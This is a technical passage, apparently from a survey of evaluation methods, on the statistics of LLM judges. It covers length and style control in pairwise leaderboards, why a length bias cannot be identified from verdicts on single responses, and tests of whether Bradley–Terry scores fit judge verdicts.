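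## Length and style: what comparisons cannot separate from quality

Swapping two responses changes only their positions, so we can measure the position effect. Swapping cannot isolate the effect of length, because a long response stays long in either position. The usual correction adds length as a term in the Bradley–Terry model and treats the remaining scores as quality with the effect of length removed. Whether the data can support this correction depends on whether each score belongs to a language model or to a single response.

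### How leaderboards control for style

Arena introduced style control in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran it. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the model includes four features of each pair of answers: the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. If $z_k$ is the normalised difference in feature $k$, the log-odds that A wins are

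$$u_A-u_B+\sum_k c_k z_k.$$

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and the other three were 0.031 or less. One unit of normalised length would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. With the style terms in the model, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

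*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if their answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and computes the win rate that the other terms predict. The correction moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers from 22.9% to 41.9% when it was told to be concise, and from 64.3% to 51.6% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

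### Why more verdicts don't help

Now suppose we want to score single responses, for instance to pick the best five out of 30. Each response $i$ has its own score $u_i$ and a fixed feature $x_i$, such as its length. If A comes first, the log-odds that the judge picks it are

$$u_A-u_B+c\,(x_A-x_B)+b,$$

where $c$ is the supposed length bias and $b$ the position effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that verdicts can't determine $c$. Choose any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to every score and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The log-odds become

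$$(u_A+\delta x_A)-(u_B+\delta x_B)+(c-\delta)(x_A-x_B)+b,$$

and every term with $\delta$ cancels. The new parameters predict exactly the same choice rates for every pair in both display orders. All we can learn from verdicts is each response's apparent score, $u_i+c\,x_i$.

The next table shows three explanations of the same verdicts. Terse responses have $x=0$ and elaborate ones have $x=1$.

| Response | Style | Quality if $c=0$ | Quality if $c=1$ | Quality if $c=2$ |
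|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Terse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Elaborate | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | Terse | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | Elaborate | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Without a position effect, B beats A 62% of the time in all three columns, but B is the best response in the first column and A is the best in the other two. Comparing only responses of the same style shows that A is 2 points better than C and that B is 1 point better than D, but not how the terse pair compares with the elaborate pair.

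The scores can't absorb the position effect in this way, because each response has only one score, which can't be higher when the response comes first and lower when it comes second.

Xu and colleagues also checked the result on real verdicts from four open-weight judges. They fixed $c$ at a range of values and refitted everything else each time. In each of the 48 pools of responses, the log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places at every value of $c$, whether the pool had 240 comparisons or 6,320. The experiment could hardly have come out differently, because the invariance is algebraically exact. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not surprise a specialist in psychological measurement, but researchers who correct LLM judges still report $c$ as if they had estimated it from the data.

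### What the penalty decides

Software returns a value for $c$ anyway, because these fits usually penalise large scores and coefficients. Among the many settings that fit the verdicts equally well, the penalty selects the one with the smallest numbers. Write $\phi_i$ for the apparent scores, and let $r$ be the weight of the penalty on $c$ relative to the penalty on the scores. If there are enough verdicts to fix the apparent scores, the result is

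$$\hat c=\frac{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2+r}.$$

With a small $r$, the estimate of $c$ is close to the slope from regressing the apparent scores on length. In the table, the elaborate responses have apparent scores 1 point higher on average than the terse ones. With $r=0.1$, as in most of Xu and colleagues' fits, the estimate of $c$ is 0.91.

The fit therefore attributes nearly all of the elaborate responses' average advantage to bias, which is correct only if elaborate responses are no better on average. Tuning the penalty on the same verdicts only changes how strongly the fit applies this assumption.

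### Where the correction helped and where it hurt

To see how well the correction can work, Xu and colleagues wrote answers about the Moon whose quality they knew. Each answer had six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the answers, they followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that carried no information. They added these clauses almost independently of quality, so the correction's assumption held by design. Each pool had 30 answers, five of them fully correct. Recall is the share of those five that the fitted scores ranked in the top five.

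| Judge | Pools | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first five judges, all cheap but competent, gained 0.20 to 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant, because the other three judges had too few pools for the test to reach significance. Seven of the full set of 15 judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five correct answers without help, so they had no room to improve. Spotting false statements about the Moon is easy for a strong model, so perfect recall here doesn't rule out a length bias on harder questions.

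The gains came more from the assumption than from the particular model. When Xu and colleagues fitted ordinary scores and then subtracted the part that length predicted, recall averaged 0.85 across the five judges, the same as with the full model. However, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias.

Correcting for length reduced recall on two existing data sets. In SummEval, a set of summaries rated by humans, longer summaries tend to have higher ratings, and the correction reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. SummEval is the stronger evidence because Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, which may itself favour long answers.

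In simulations by Xu and colleagues, correcting for length helps less as the correlation between quality and length rises, and eventually does harm. The harm began at a correlation of about 0.5 in the standard setting, but this point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 as they varied the setting. Correcting a strong bias still helps at correlations where correcting a weak one does harm. The correlation at which harm begins can't serve as a practical threshold, because neither the strength of the bias nor the correlation between quality and length can be determined from verdicts alone.

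### When each score belongs to a model

The invariance argument mostly doesn't apply to leaderboards, because each model has one score but writes answers of many lengths. Suppose A and B each win half of the comparisons in which their answers are equally long, but A wins 73% when its answer is one unit longer. The models' scores are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the change, and $c$ must be 1. If A's answers were always one unit longer than B's, we would see only the 73% and couldn't tell whether A was better or just more verbose.

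Leaving position aside, the data fail to identify $c$ only if we can assign each model a fixed number so that the length difference in every comparison equals the difference between the two models' numbers. Real answers vary too much in length for that. Liu and colleagues estimated a length coefficient for each judge, but it improved their predictions far less than the position term did.

Other features can still be fixed for each model. With only one judge, whether a model comes from the judge's own family is such a feature. Using several judges doesn't always solve the problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with two families, each with one model and one judge, in which every judge picks each model half the time. The models could be equally good and the judges unbiased, or the first model could be 1 point better, with the first judge biased against its own family by 1 point and the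 second biased towards its own by 1 point. A judge from a third family would distinguish the two explanations.

This casts doubt on the estimate in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that GPT-4 adds 0.41 to the log-odds of models from its own family on MT-Bench. If GPT-4 gave all the verdicts, the data can't separate favouritism from those models being better, and the estimate depends on the penalty.

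### Bias or a sign of quality

Even when we can estimate a style coefficient, it may not measure bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* finds a length coefficient of 0.163 on MT-Bench, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, and concludes that the judge prefers longer responses "irrespective of content quality". But the regression includes only an average score for each model, not the quality of each answer. If a model writes more on the prompts where it works through every step, and those answers are better, the coefficient will be positive even if the judge ignores length. Subtracting the estimated length effect would then penalise models that show their work. LMSYS raises the same possibility about its own coefficients.

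Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a way for a developer to cheat. The developer cuts all of a model's answers down to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the bad results now coincide with short answers, the regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Applied to GPT-4's answers, this method gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, although the actual win rate was 3.7%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by making the regression attribute poor results to the model before length.

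Human votes provide outside evidence of how much a judge favours length. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, which suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured longer answers more than Arena's voters did. This doesn't establish how much length should count, since Arena's voters favoured longer answers too.

Some features are hard to classify as either style or content. Arena later added emoji and tone to its style control, using a language model to classify the tone of each chatbot's responses. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. In those conversations, the user requested a harsh tone, so removing its effect would remove part of the quality.

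Style effects also differ between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena made plain Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style had different effects there. An entry from May 2026 reports that Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the earlier replies. Because Arena picks the models at random, the same model sometimes has this advantage and sometimes doesn't, for reasons unrelated to its quality. This makes the effect easier to interpret than that of length, which is not assigned at random.

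### Two ways to get the missing information

One solution is to vary length while keeping the content the same. Xu and colleagues wrote a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and gave both versions one shared score. When a judge compares the two, the score cancels, so the log-odds depend only on $c$ and the position effect. If a judge with no position effect picks the elaborate version 80% of the time, $c$ is 1.39.

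They then repeated the likelihood test on these pairs. The table shows how much the log-likelihood varied as they moved $c$ by up to 1 point on either side of its estimate, first with a separate score for each version and then with a shared one.

| Number of contents | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared score | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

With shared scores, more data does help. The method needs no human labels, but it requires twice as many responses and control over how they are written. It also assumes that the two versions are equally good. This is safe when the extra clauses contain no information, but a longer explanation may be more useful to a reader. The estimate also may not apply to other kinds of length. GPT-4o-mini always preferred elaborate answers to terse ones with the same content, but it penalised obvious filler.

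The other solution is to collect a few trusted labels. Xu and colleagues' "anchor gate" applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. They tested the gate with five judges on 60 pools, drawing 100 different sets of labels for each pool. With five labels, the gate wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. Because there were only 60 pools, the true share of pools with such errors could still be as high as 6%. The DIAL method goes further and uses human comparisons to adjust the scores themselves.

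The gate often fails to turn on a correction that would help. On pools where length was unrelated to quality, it turned the correction on 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. Recall with 40 labels averaged 0.76, compared with 0.61 without correction and 0.85 with the correction always on. At July 2026 prices, 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons. One set of labels can serve many pools, as long as length has the same relation to quality in all of them. For a single pool, GPT-5.1 could instead make the comparisons for about $0.28, with a recall of 0.93 and no correction.

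Labels from a strong judge are only as reliable as the judge. If the judge also favours long answers, uncorrected scores will agree with its labels more than they should, and the gate will leave the length bias in place.

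## How to test whether a latent score fits

Verdicts can still contradict the Bradley–Terry equation after we correct for position and length. We can't detect this from the fitted scores, which were the same with a strong cycle as without one in the earlier example with 45 verdicts. To test the model, we have to check whether the win rates of the individual pairs are compatible with each other.

### A single triple

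Suppose a judge compares three responses 100 times per pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 60 times. Under the product rule, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. Here this cycle sum is

$$0.85+0.85-0.41=1.29.$$

Each estimated log-odds has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, so the standard error of the sum is $\sqrt{0.048+0.048+0.042}=0.37$. The sum is 3.5 standard errors from zero. If the product rule were true, a sum at least this far from zero would occur in about one in 2,000 experiments.

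The cycle sum also measures how much more likely cycles are in one direction than the other. If we draw one verdict per pair, we get A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 19.6%. The opposite cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 5.4%. The first is 3.63 times as likely, and the logarithm of 3.63 is 1.29, the cycle sum. A Bradley–Terry judge also produces cycles, but both directions are equally likely.

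The looser conditions from the section on random-utility models give different answers for these rates.

| Condition | A should beat C | Met by the observed 60%? | What a true violation rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | exactly 84.5% | No | Bradley–Terry scores |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | No | One score each, with independent, identically distributed noise |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | No | Jointly normal noise |
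| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | Yes | A ranking that agrees with every majority |
| Triangle inequality | at least 40% | Yes | Any distribution over rankings |

Only the violation of the product rule is well established. The closest rates that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity are 66.7% for all three pairs, and a judge with those rates would show a violation at least as large as the observed one about 8% of the time. With 200 verdicts per pair and the same observed rates, this would fall to about 2%.

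A distribution over rankings can reproduce the three rates exactly. For example, the judge could use the order A > B > C in 60% of runs, C > B > A in 20%, B > C > A in 10%, and C > A > B in 10%. So we can reject Bradley–Terry for this judge without concluding that its preferences are incoherent.

### From one triple to the whole table

The standard tests of overall fit compare the observed wins with the wins the fitted model predicts. For the triple, the best Bradley–Terry scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 60.3% of the time, B beats C 60.3% of the time and A beats C 69.7% of the time. It therefore predicts the most lopsided result for A against C, which is the closest pair in the data.

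Two statistics add up such discrepancies. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $n_{ij}$ for the number of comparisons, the deviance and the Pearson statistic are

$$D=2\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\ln\frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}p_{ij}},\qquad X^2=\sum_{i<j}\frac{(w_{ij}-n_{ij}p_{ij})^2}{n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}.$$

If the model is correct and every pair has many verdicts, both statistics approximately follow a chi-squared distribution. Its mean is its degrees of freedom, which equal the number of pairs compared minus the number of free scores. The triple has three pairs and two free scores, so it has one degree of freedom. Both statistics are about 12.4, far above 3.84, the value each would exceed 5% of the time if the model were correct. The squared ratio of the cycle sum to its standard error is nearly the same, at 12.1, because the three rates can depart from the product rule in only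 one way.

A test on all 190 pairs of 20 models has 171 degrees of freedom, so the statistic must exceed roughly 200 to be significant at the 5% level. One poorly fitting triple that adds 12 to the statistic could easily go unnoticed. A global test therefore works best when many pairs each fit slightly poorly.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when pairs have few verdicts. With only one verdict per pair, the deviance depends entirely on the fitted scores, so a cycle and a consistent order with the same total wins give the same deviance. Whenever counts are small, a safer test is to simulate many sets of verdicts from the fitted model and count how often the simulated Pearson statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

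Statisticians also use the Pearson statistic to correct for verdicts that vary more than independent draws would. Bakshi and colleagues found a value of 1.71 per degree of freedom in their 2024 Arena data. Dividing their likelihood-ratio statistic for related models by this number reduced it from 177.6 to 104, which was still highly significant. This correction makes sense for a test of one specific extra term but not for the global test, because dividing the Pearson statistic by its own value per degree of freedom always makes the fit look perfect.

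### Direct and indirect evidence

Misfit is easier to interpret if we can see which pairs cause it. For any two models, we can estimate the score gap directly, from their own comparisons, or indirectly, through opponents they share. If both have faced a third model, the indirect estimate is the first model's log-odds of beating it minus the second's. In the triple, the direct log-odds of A over C are 0.41 and the indirect estimate through B is 1.69, and the difference between them is the cycle sum.

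Bakshi and colleagues compared direct and indirect log-odds for every pair with at least three shared opponents, giving more weight to the more precise indirect estimates. Under Bradley–Terry, a plot of direct against indirect log-odds should have a slope of 1. A slope above 1 within a group, such as versions of the same model, means that verdicts within that group are more decisive than expected from results against outside opponents.

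The slope alone can be misleading. Random error in the indirect estimates flattens it, and the slope can change with the size of the score gap if the logistic curve is wrong. Bakshi and colleagues therefore compared related models with unrelated ones reweighted to have the same distribution of score gaps. They also checked unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other and found no extra decisiveness.

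### Splitting the table into scores and cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, divide the whole table of log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't. The method is usually called HodgeRank. It finds the scores whose differences are closest to the observed log-odds by least squares, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. With equal weights, the triple splits like this:

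| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed log-odds | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Score part | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Cyclic part | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

The cyclic part has the same value from A to B, B to C and C to A, and these three values add up to the full cycle sum of 1.29. Because the two parts are orthogonal, their sums of squares add up to that of the table (1.05 + 0.55 = 1.60). The cyclic part makes up 35% of the total sum of squares.

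That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it is noise. A table of 20 models has 190 pairwise log-odds, but the scores can fit only 19 independent dimensions of their variation. If the models were equally good and the verdicts were coin flips, about 90% of the sum of squares would be cyclic. A leaderboard of closely matched models can therefore have a large cyclic share without any real cycles.

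A table with missing pairs can be inconsistent even if every triple in it is consistent. Suppose six models form a ring, and the judge compares each only with its two neighbours. There are no triples to test, but the log-odds around the ring may still not add up to zero. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency harmonic and separate it from the kind that shows up in triples. When the judge has compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero.

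The distinction affects which parts of a ranking we can trust. Jiang and colleagues argue that if most inconsistencies are local, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be meaningless while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is reliable.

HodgeRank needs finite log-odds, so if one response won every comparison with another, we have to add imaginary results first. The size of the cyclic part then depends partly on how many we add.

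### A significance test for the cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues proposed the leftover sum of squares as a "certificate of reliability", but they gave no threshold for it. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, supply one for continuous outcomes such as points margins. Their statistic is

$$R=\sum_{\text{pairs}}n_{ij}\big(\bar y_{ij}-(\hat u_i-\hat u_j)\big)^2,$$

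where $\bar y_{ij}$ is the average margin between $i$ and $j$. If scores explain all the average margins and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance $\sigma^2$, then $R/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with the degrees of freedom given above.

The traditional alternative, from Kendall and Smith in 1940, counts the triples whose majorities form a cycle and ignores the size of each margin. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and made two overlapping triples inconsistent. Their test detected the misfit in 82% of simulations. The Kendall–Smith count detected it in 8%, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

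Unequal numbers of comparisons can make the test miss a misfit. In another simulation, the inconsistent triple had 20 comparisons per pair, while most other pairs had no more than five. The statistic computed from all pairs detected the misfit 11% of the time, because the sparse pairs contributed mostly noise. When Singh and Davidov used only pairs with at least 20 comparisons, the detection rate rose to 69%.

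Targeting specific triples helps even more, but only if they are the right ones. When three triples had moderate inconsistencies, a test aimed at exactly those triples detected them 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the general test. When the inconsistencies were larger but the targeted test was aimed at the wrong triples, it detected them 35% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the general test. Bakshi and colleagues' test of related models is a targeted test with three degrees of freedom instead of thousands. They chose the groups from public information about the models before looking at the votes.

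For win-or-lose verdicts, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing the margins with win rates and the score gaps with Bradley–Terry probabilities. This resembles the Pearson statistic without the division by $p(1-p)$. They report that it works in preliminary experiments but is not fully satisfactory, because it ignores the fact that the data are binary. The Pearson statistic with simulated thresholds is the better choice for ordinary win-or-lose verdicts.

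The continuous version may suit judges that report probabilities. We can treat the judge's log-odds on each prompt as one margin. If the product rule holds on every prompt, it also holds for log-odds averaged over prompts, which isn't true of averaged win rates. But the equal-variance assumption is doubtful for these log-odds, so we should set the threshold by resampling prompts.

### Testing strong transitivity

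All the tests so far assume a particular link between score gaps and outcomes. Chawla and colleagues wanted to test whether a single score could fit with any increasing curve. Their test works as follows:

1. Give each item its average win rate against all the others, called its Borda count, and order every triple by these averages.
2. For each triple, calculate how far the rate of the first item over the third falls short of the larger of the other two rates. Count a shortfall as zero if there isn't one, and average over all triples.
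3. Fit an increasing curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference between the two Borda counts.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of verdicts from this curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair as in the real data, and see how often the average shortfall is at least as large as the observed one.

In the triple, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. The fitted curve is flat at 66.7%, and a shortfall that large appears in roughly one simulation in eight, so the test doesn't reject the single-score model. This agrees with the earlier calculation.

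Borda counts only approximate scores, and the approximation can be inaccurate. For example, ten responses might fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with scores of 6, 4, 0.5, 0.25 (six times) and 0. The best response beats the second 88% of the time, and their Borda counts differ by 0.10. The response at 0.5 beats the one at 0 only 62% of the time, but their Borda counts differ by 0.11. No increasing function of the Borda difference can reproduce both rates, so the simulations start from the wrong rates even though every response has a single score. Anyone using the test should first run it on artificial verdicts from a Bradley–Terry judge with a similar spread of scores and check that it rarely rejects.

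### Predicting held-out verdicts

We can also test the single score by its predictions. We fit Bradley–Terry and a richer model to some of the verdicts and compare their log loss on the rest. The richer model might add a few terms for known facts, such as position, or learn several numbers per response, which allows cycles.

If we hold out a random fifth of the verdicts, most pairs also appear in the training data, so a flexible model can do well by memorising their win rates. Holding out whole pairs instead tests whether the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new pairs. Bakshi and colleagues did both, and also predicted later votes from earlier ones.

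Even serious misfit makes only a small difference to log loss. In the triple, Bradley–Terry is off by about 10 percentage points on every pair, yet its average log loss is 0.652, compared with 0.632 for the observed rates. We therefore need an interval for the difference, which we can get by resampling pairs or prompts.

Better predictions alone don't show what caused the improvement. Bakshi and colleagues tested each part of their correction separately and found that most of the gain came from a better treatment of ties. Chawla and colleagues compared three models: one list of scores, one list plus random coin flips, and a mixture of up to five lists. The second model is a useful control because coin flips change the curve without adding another ranking. But they acknowledge that noise correlated between items could also explain the mixture's success.

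Even if a richer model predicts no better, Bradley–Terry may still be wrong, because the right extra structure may be too hard to learn from the verdicts alone.

### Three causes of misfit

A significant result could mean that the logistic curve is wrong, that we left out something that affects the verdicts, or that no single score fits. The table gives an example of each.

| Judge | A over B | B over C | A over C |
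|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4, 2 and 0, but a coin flip in 20% of verdicts | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Scores of 0, 1 and 2, a bonus of 1.5 for coming first, always alphabetical order | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| One of three rankings, chosen at random | 67% | 67% | 33% |

In the first row, the curve is wrong because Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, while the coin flips keep every win rate below 90%. A larger score gap still means a higher win rate, so the ranking is unaffected and only the predicted probabilities need correcting.

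*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns the curve relating score gap to win rate from the data. The method first fits scores with the logistic curve. It then sorts the pairs by score gap and, wherever a larger gap goes with a lower win rate, averages the rates until the curve never falls. It refits the scores with the new curve, then repeats the sorting, averaging and refitting. The fit to the training data never gets worse, but the method may not reach the best possible solution.

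For our triple with rates of 70%, 70% and 60%, the learned curve is flat at 66.7%, and the deviance falls from 12.4 to 3.0, so most of the misfit could come from the assumed curve. But this is weak evidence, because with only three items a free curve can fit any rates that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A learned curve can also reach 0% or 100%, and then a single held-out verdict that contradicts it makes the log loss infinite. Squared error stays finite in that case.

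The second and third rows of the table look almost the same but have different causes. If we swap the display order, the second judge usually prefers B to A, C to B and C to A, so its cycle disappears, while the third judge gives the same rates as before. Without the swap, a position term can be misleading. Suppose the judge in our 70%, 70%, 60% example always saw the responses in alphabetical order. A model with a position effect of 1.29 would then fit the three rates perfectly and rank C first and A last, the reverse of what the raw rates suggest. If we record each pair's rate separately for each order, we have six rates and three degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

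The procedure itself can also introduce omitted influences. Chawla and colleagues label the two items with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them for every rerun and both display orders. If the model picks some letters more often than others, each pair gets its own constant shift. Their separate tests for each prompt wording and display order can't remove this shift, and more reruns make the resulting misfit more statistically significant. Drawing new letters for every run would average the shift out.

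When each model has a single score, mixing prompts can also cause misfit, as in the earlier three-prompt example, even if one score per response would fit.

### The order of the checks

Some of these causes can imitate others, so the order in which we check them matters. With balanced display orders, for instance, a constant position effect turns the logistic curve into a different increasing curve. If we learned the curve first, it would absorb the position effect and we would never notice it. A sensible sequence is:

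1. Show every pair in both orders, with fresh labels each time, and record the order, the prompt and any ties.
2. Fit Bradley–Terry with a position term and any features that vary independently of the scores. Test the fit on the separate orders, not on their averages.
3. If the scores belong to models, repeat the test within each type of prompt. Misfit that disappears points to scores that differ between types of prompt.
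4. Replace the logistic curve with a learned one. If the remaining misfit is no larger than in simulated verdicts from that curve, a single score is still enough.
5. Otherwise, compare direct with indirect log-odds to find the pairs responsible. If they are mostly near-copies, correlated noise is a likely explanation.
6. Test whether the majorities form a cycle, and whether the rates violate the triangle inequality. A reliable cycle rules out any single ranking, and a violation of the triangle inequality also rules out random switching between rankings, unless the judge makes errors at different rates on different pairs.
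7. Check the conclusion by predicting pairs that played no part in the earlier steps.

If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair in the same order, much of this sequence of tests can't be run on single responses. Every win rate is 0% or 100%, so any consistent ranking fits Bradley–Terry with very large score gaps, and only a cycle can contradict the model.

### False alarms

Repeated verdicts on the same prompts can make ordinary variation look like misfit. Suppose A, B and C are models, and the 100 verdicts per pair are ten reruns on each of ten prompts. With the correlation of 0.8 from the section on fitting, 100 verdicts are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The standard error of the cycle sum rises from 0.37 to 1.06, and a sum of 1.29 is no longer surprising. To allow for this, we resample whole prompts and recalculate the cycle sum each time. If A, B and C are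 instead three fixed responses and we only want to know about this judge's verdicts on them, the reruns are the relevant sample and this adjustment isn't needed.

Searching through triples also produces false alarms. Twenty models form 1,140 triples, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 57 even if Bradley–Terry were exactly right. A cycle sum as extreme as ours has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring in one triple chosen in advance, so we would expect about 0.6 such triples among the 1,140. A triple found by searching needs a much stricter threshold or a fresh set of verdicts.

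Counts of cycles are especially unreliable when responses are nearly equal. If a judge picks the winner of each pair at random, a quarter of triples form a cycle. Even with score gaps of 1 between neighbouring responses, a Bradley–Terry judge that gives one verdict per pair produces cycles in 13% of triples. Taking the majority of many verdicts per pair largely removes these cycles when the responses differ in quality, but not when they are exactly equal, because each majority is still random.

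Singh and Davidov found significant misfit in all nine NBA seasons they tested, then listed the teams involved by looking for cycles in the raw head-to-head results. Many of these cycles could be due to chance, because teams meet only a few times a season. About half of the teams listed in one season were listed again in the next, compared with 39% of unlisted teams. The model also has no term for home advantage, basketball's closest equivalent to a position effect.

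### Limits of power

A test that finds no cycle may just have too few verdicts. When all win rates are near 50%, the standard error of a triple's cycle sum is about $\sqrt{12/n}$ with $n$ verdicts per pair. Detecting a sum of $s$ four times out of five at the 5% level requires about $94/s^2$ verdicts per pair. A cycle in which each response beats the next 54% of the time has a sum of 0.48, so detecting it requires just over 400 verdicts per pair.

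Pooling evidence across a table helps, but some departures from the Bradley–Terry model are too small for any test to detect reliably. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) measures how far a set of win rates is from the nearest Bradley–Terry model. It proves that the smallest departure its test can reliably detect is within a constant factor of the smallest that any test can.

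Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that the number of choices needed to test Luce's axiom on menus of any size grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the sum of the sizes of the menus being tested. For all pairs of 20 models, $d$ is 380 and its square root is about 19. For all menus of two or more of those models, $d$ is about 10.5 million and its square root is about 3,200. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of models when testing all pairs, but exponentially when testing all menus. Because these are lower bounds, a practical test may need many more choices.

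We can't test how well Bradley–Terry fits if the comparisons never form a loop. For example, if 20 models each face only the same baseline, there are 20 free scores to fit 20 win rates, so the fit is perfect whatever verdicts the judge gives. Each pair of ranked models we also compare directly adds one degree of freedom for testing the fit, so even a few such pairs allow some check on a leaderboard like AlpacaEval.

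More verdicts also can't fully identify the cause of misfit. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when utilities have jointly normal noise and there are three or more options, infinitely many combinations of scores, spreads and correlations give exactly the same pairwise rates. In the simplest case, all scores are equal and every rate is 50%, however strongly the options are correlated.

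Asking the judge to pick the best of three responses can reveal correlations that pairwise win rates don't show. Suppose A and A′ are near-copies with a correlation of 0.9, B is unrelated to both, and all three have equal scores and equal spreads. Each wins half of its pairwise comparisons, just as it would without the correlation. When the judge chooses among all three, it picks B 45% of the time and A and A′ 27.5% each. Without the correlation, it would pick each a third of the time.

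Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such three-way choices determine the scores and the full pattern of spreads and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale and any noise that shifts every option equally. The proof uses the fact that B can beat C either by being the best of the three or by coming second to A. The rate at which B beats C minus the rate at which B is best therefore gives the probability of the complete ranking A, B, C. This assumes that the judge ranks the responses the same way whether it compares two or three, and that we have balanced the three display positions.

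## What the tests find in judge verdicts and Arena votes

LLM judges rarely produce strict cycles once researchers average over both display orders. Most of the reported inconsistency comes from ties and from verdicts that flip when the order changes, and a model that gives each option a single score and adds a position effect can produce both. The stronger evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is that its predicted choice rates don't match the observed ones, especially between similar language models.

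### Ties and cycles on AlpacaEval

In the AlpacaEval study described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's choices among three models fit no ranking on 4% to 8.5% of the 805 instructions. That figure depends heavily on how they define a tie. They queried the judge twice in each display order, averaged its probabilities, and called any average between 47.5% and 52.5% a tie. A judge fails the test if its choices form a cycle, or if it rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Scores on a single scale can easily produce the second pattern, because two gaps too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

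Xu and colleagues also report results without the tie range, and nearly all the failures that remain are strict cycles. The table shows the share of instructions on which each judge failed.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One clearly best, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
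| Two close, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

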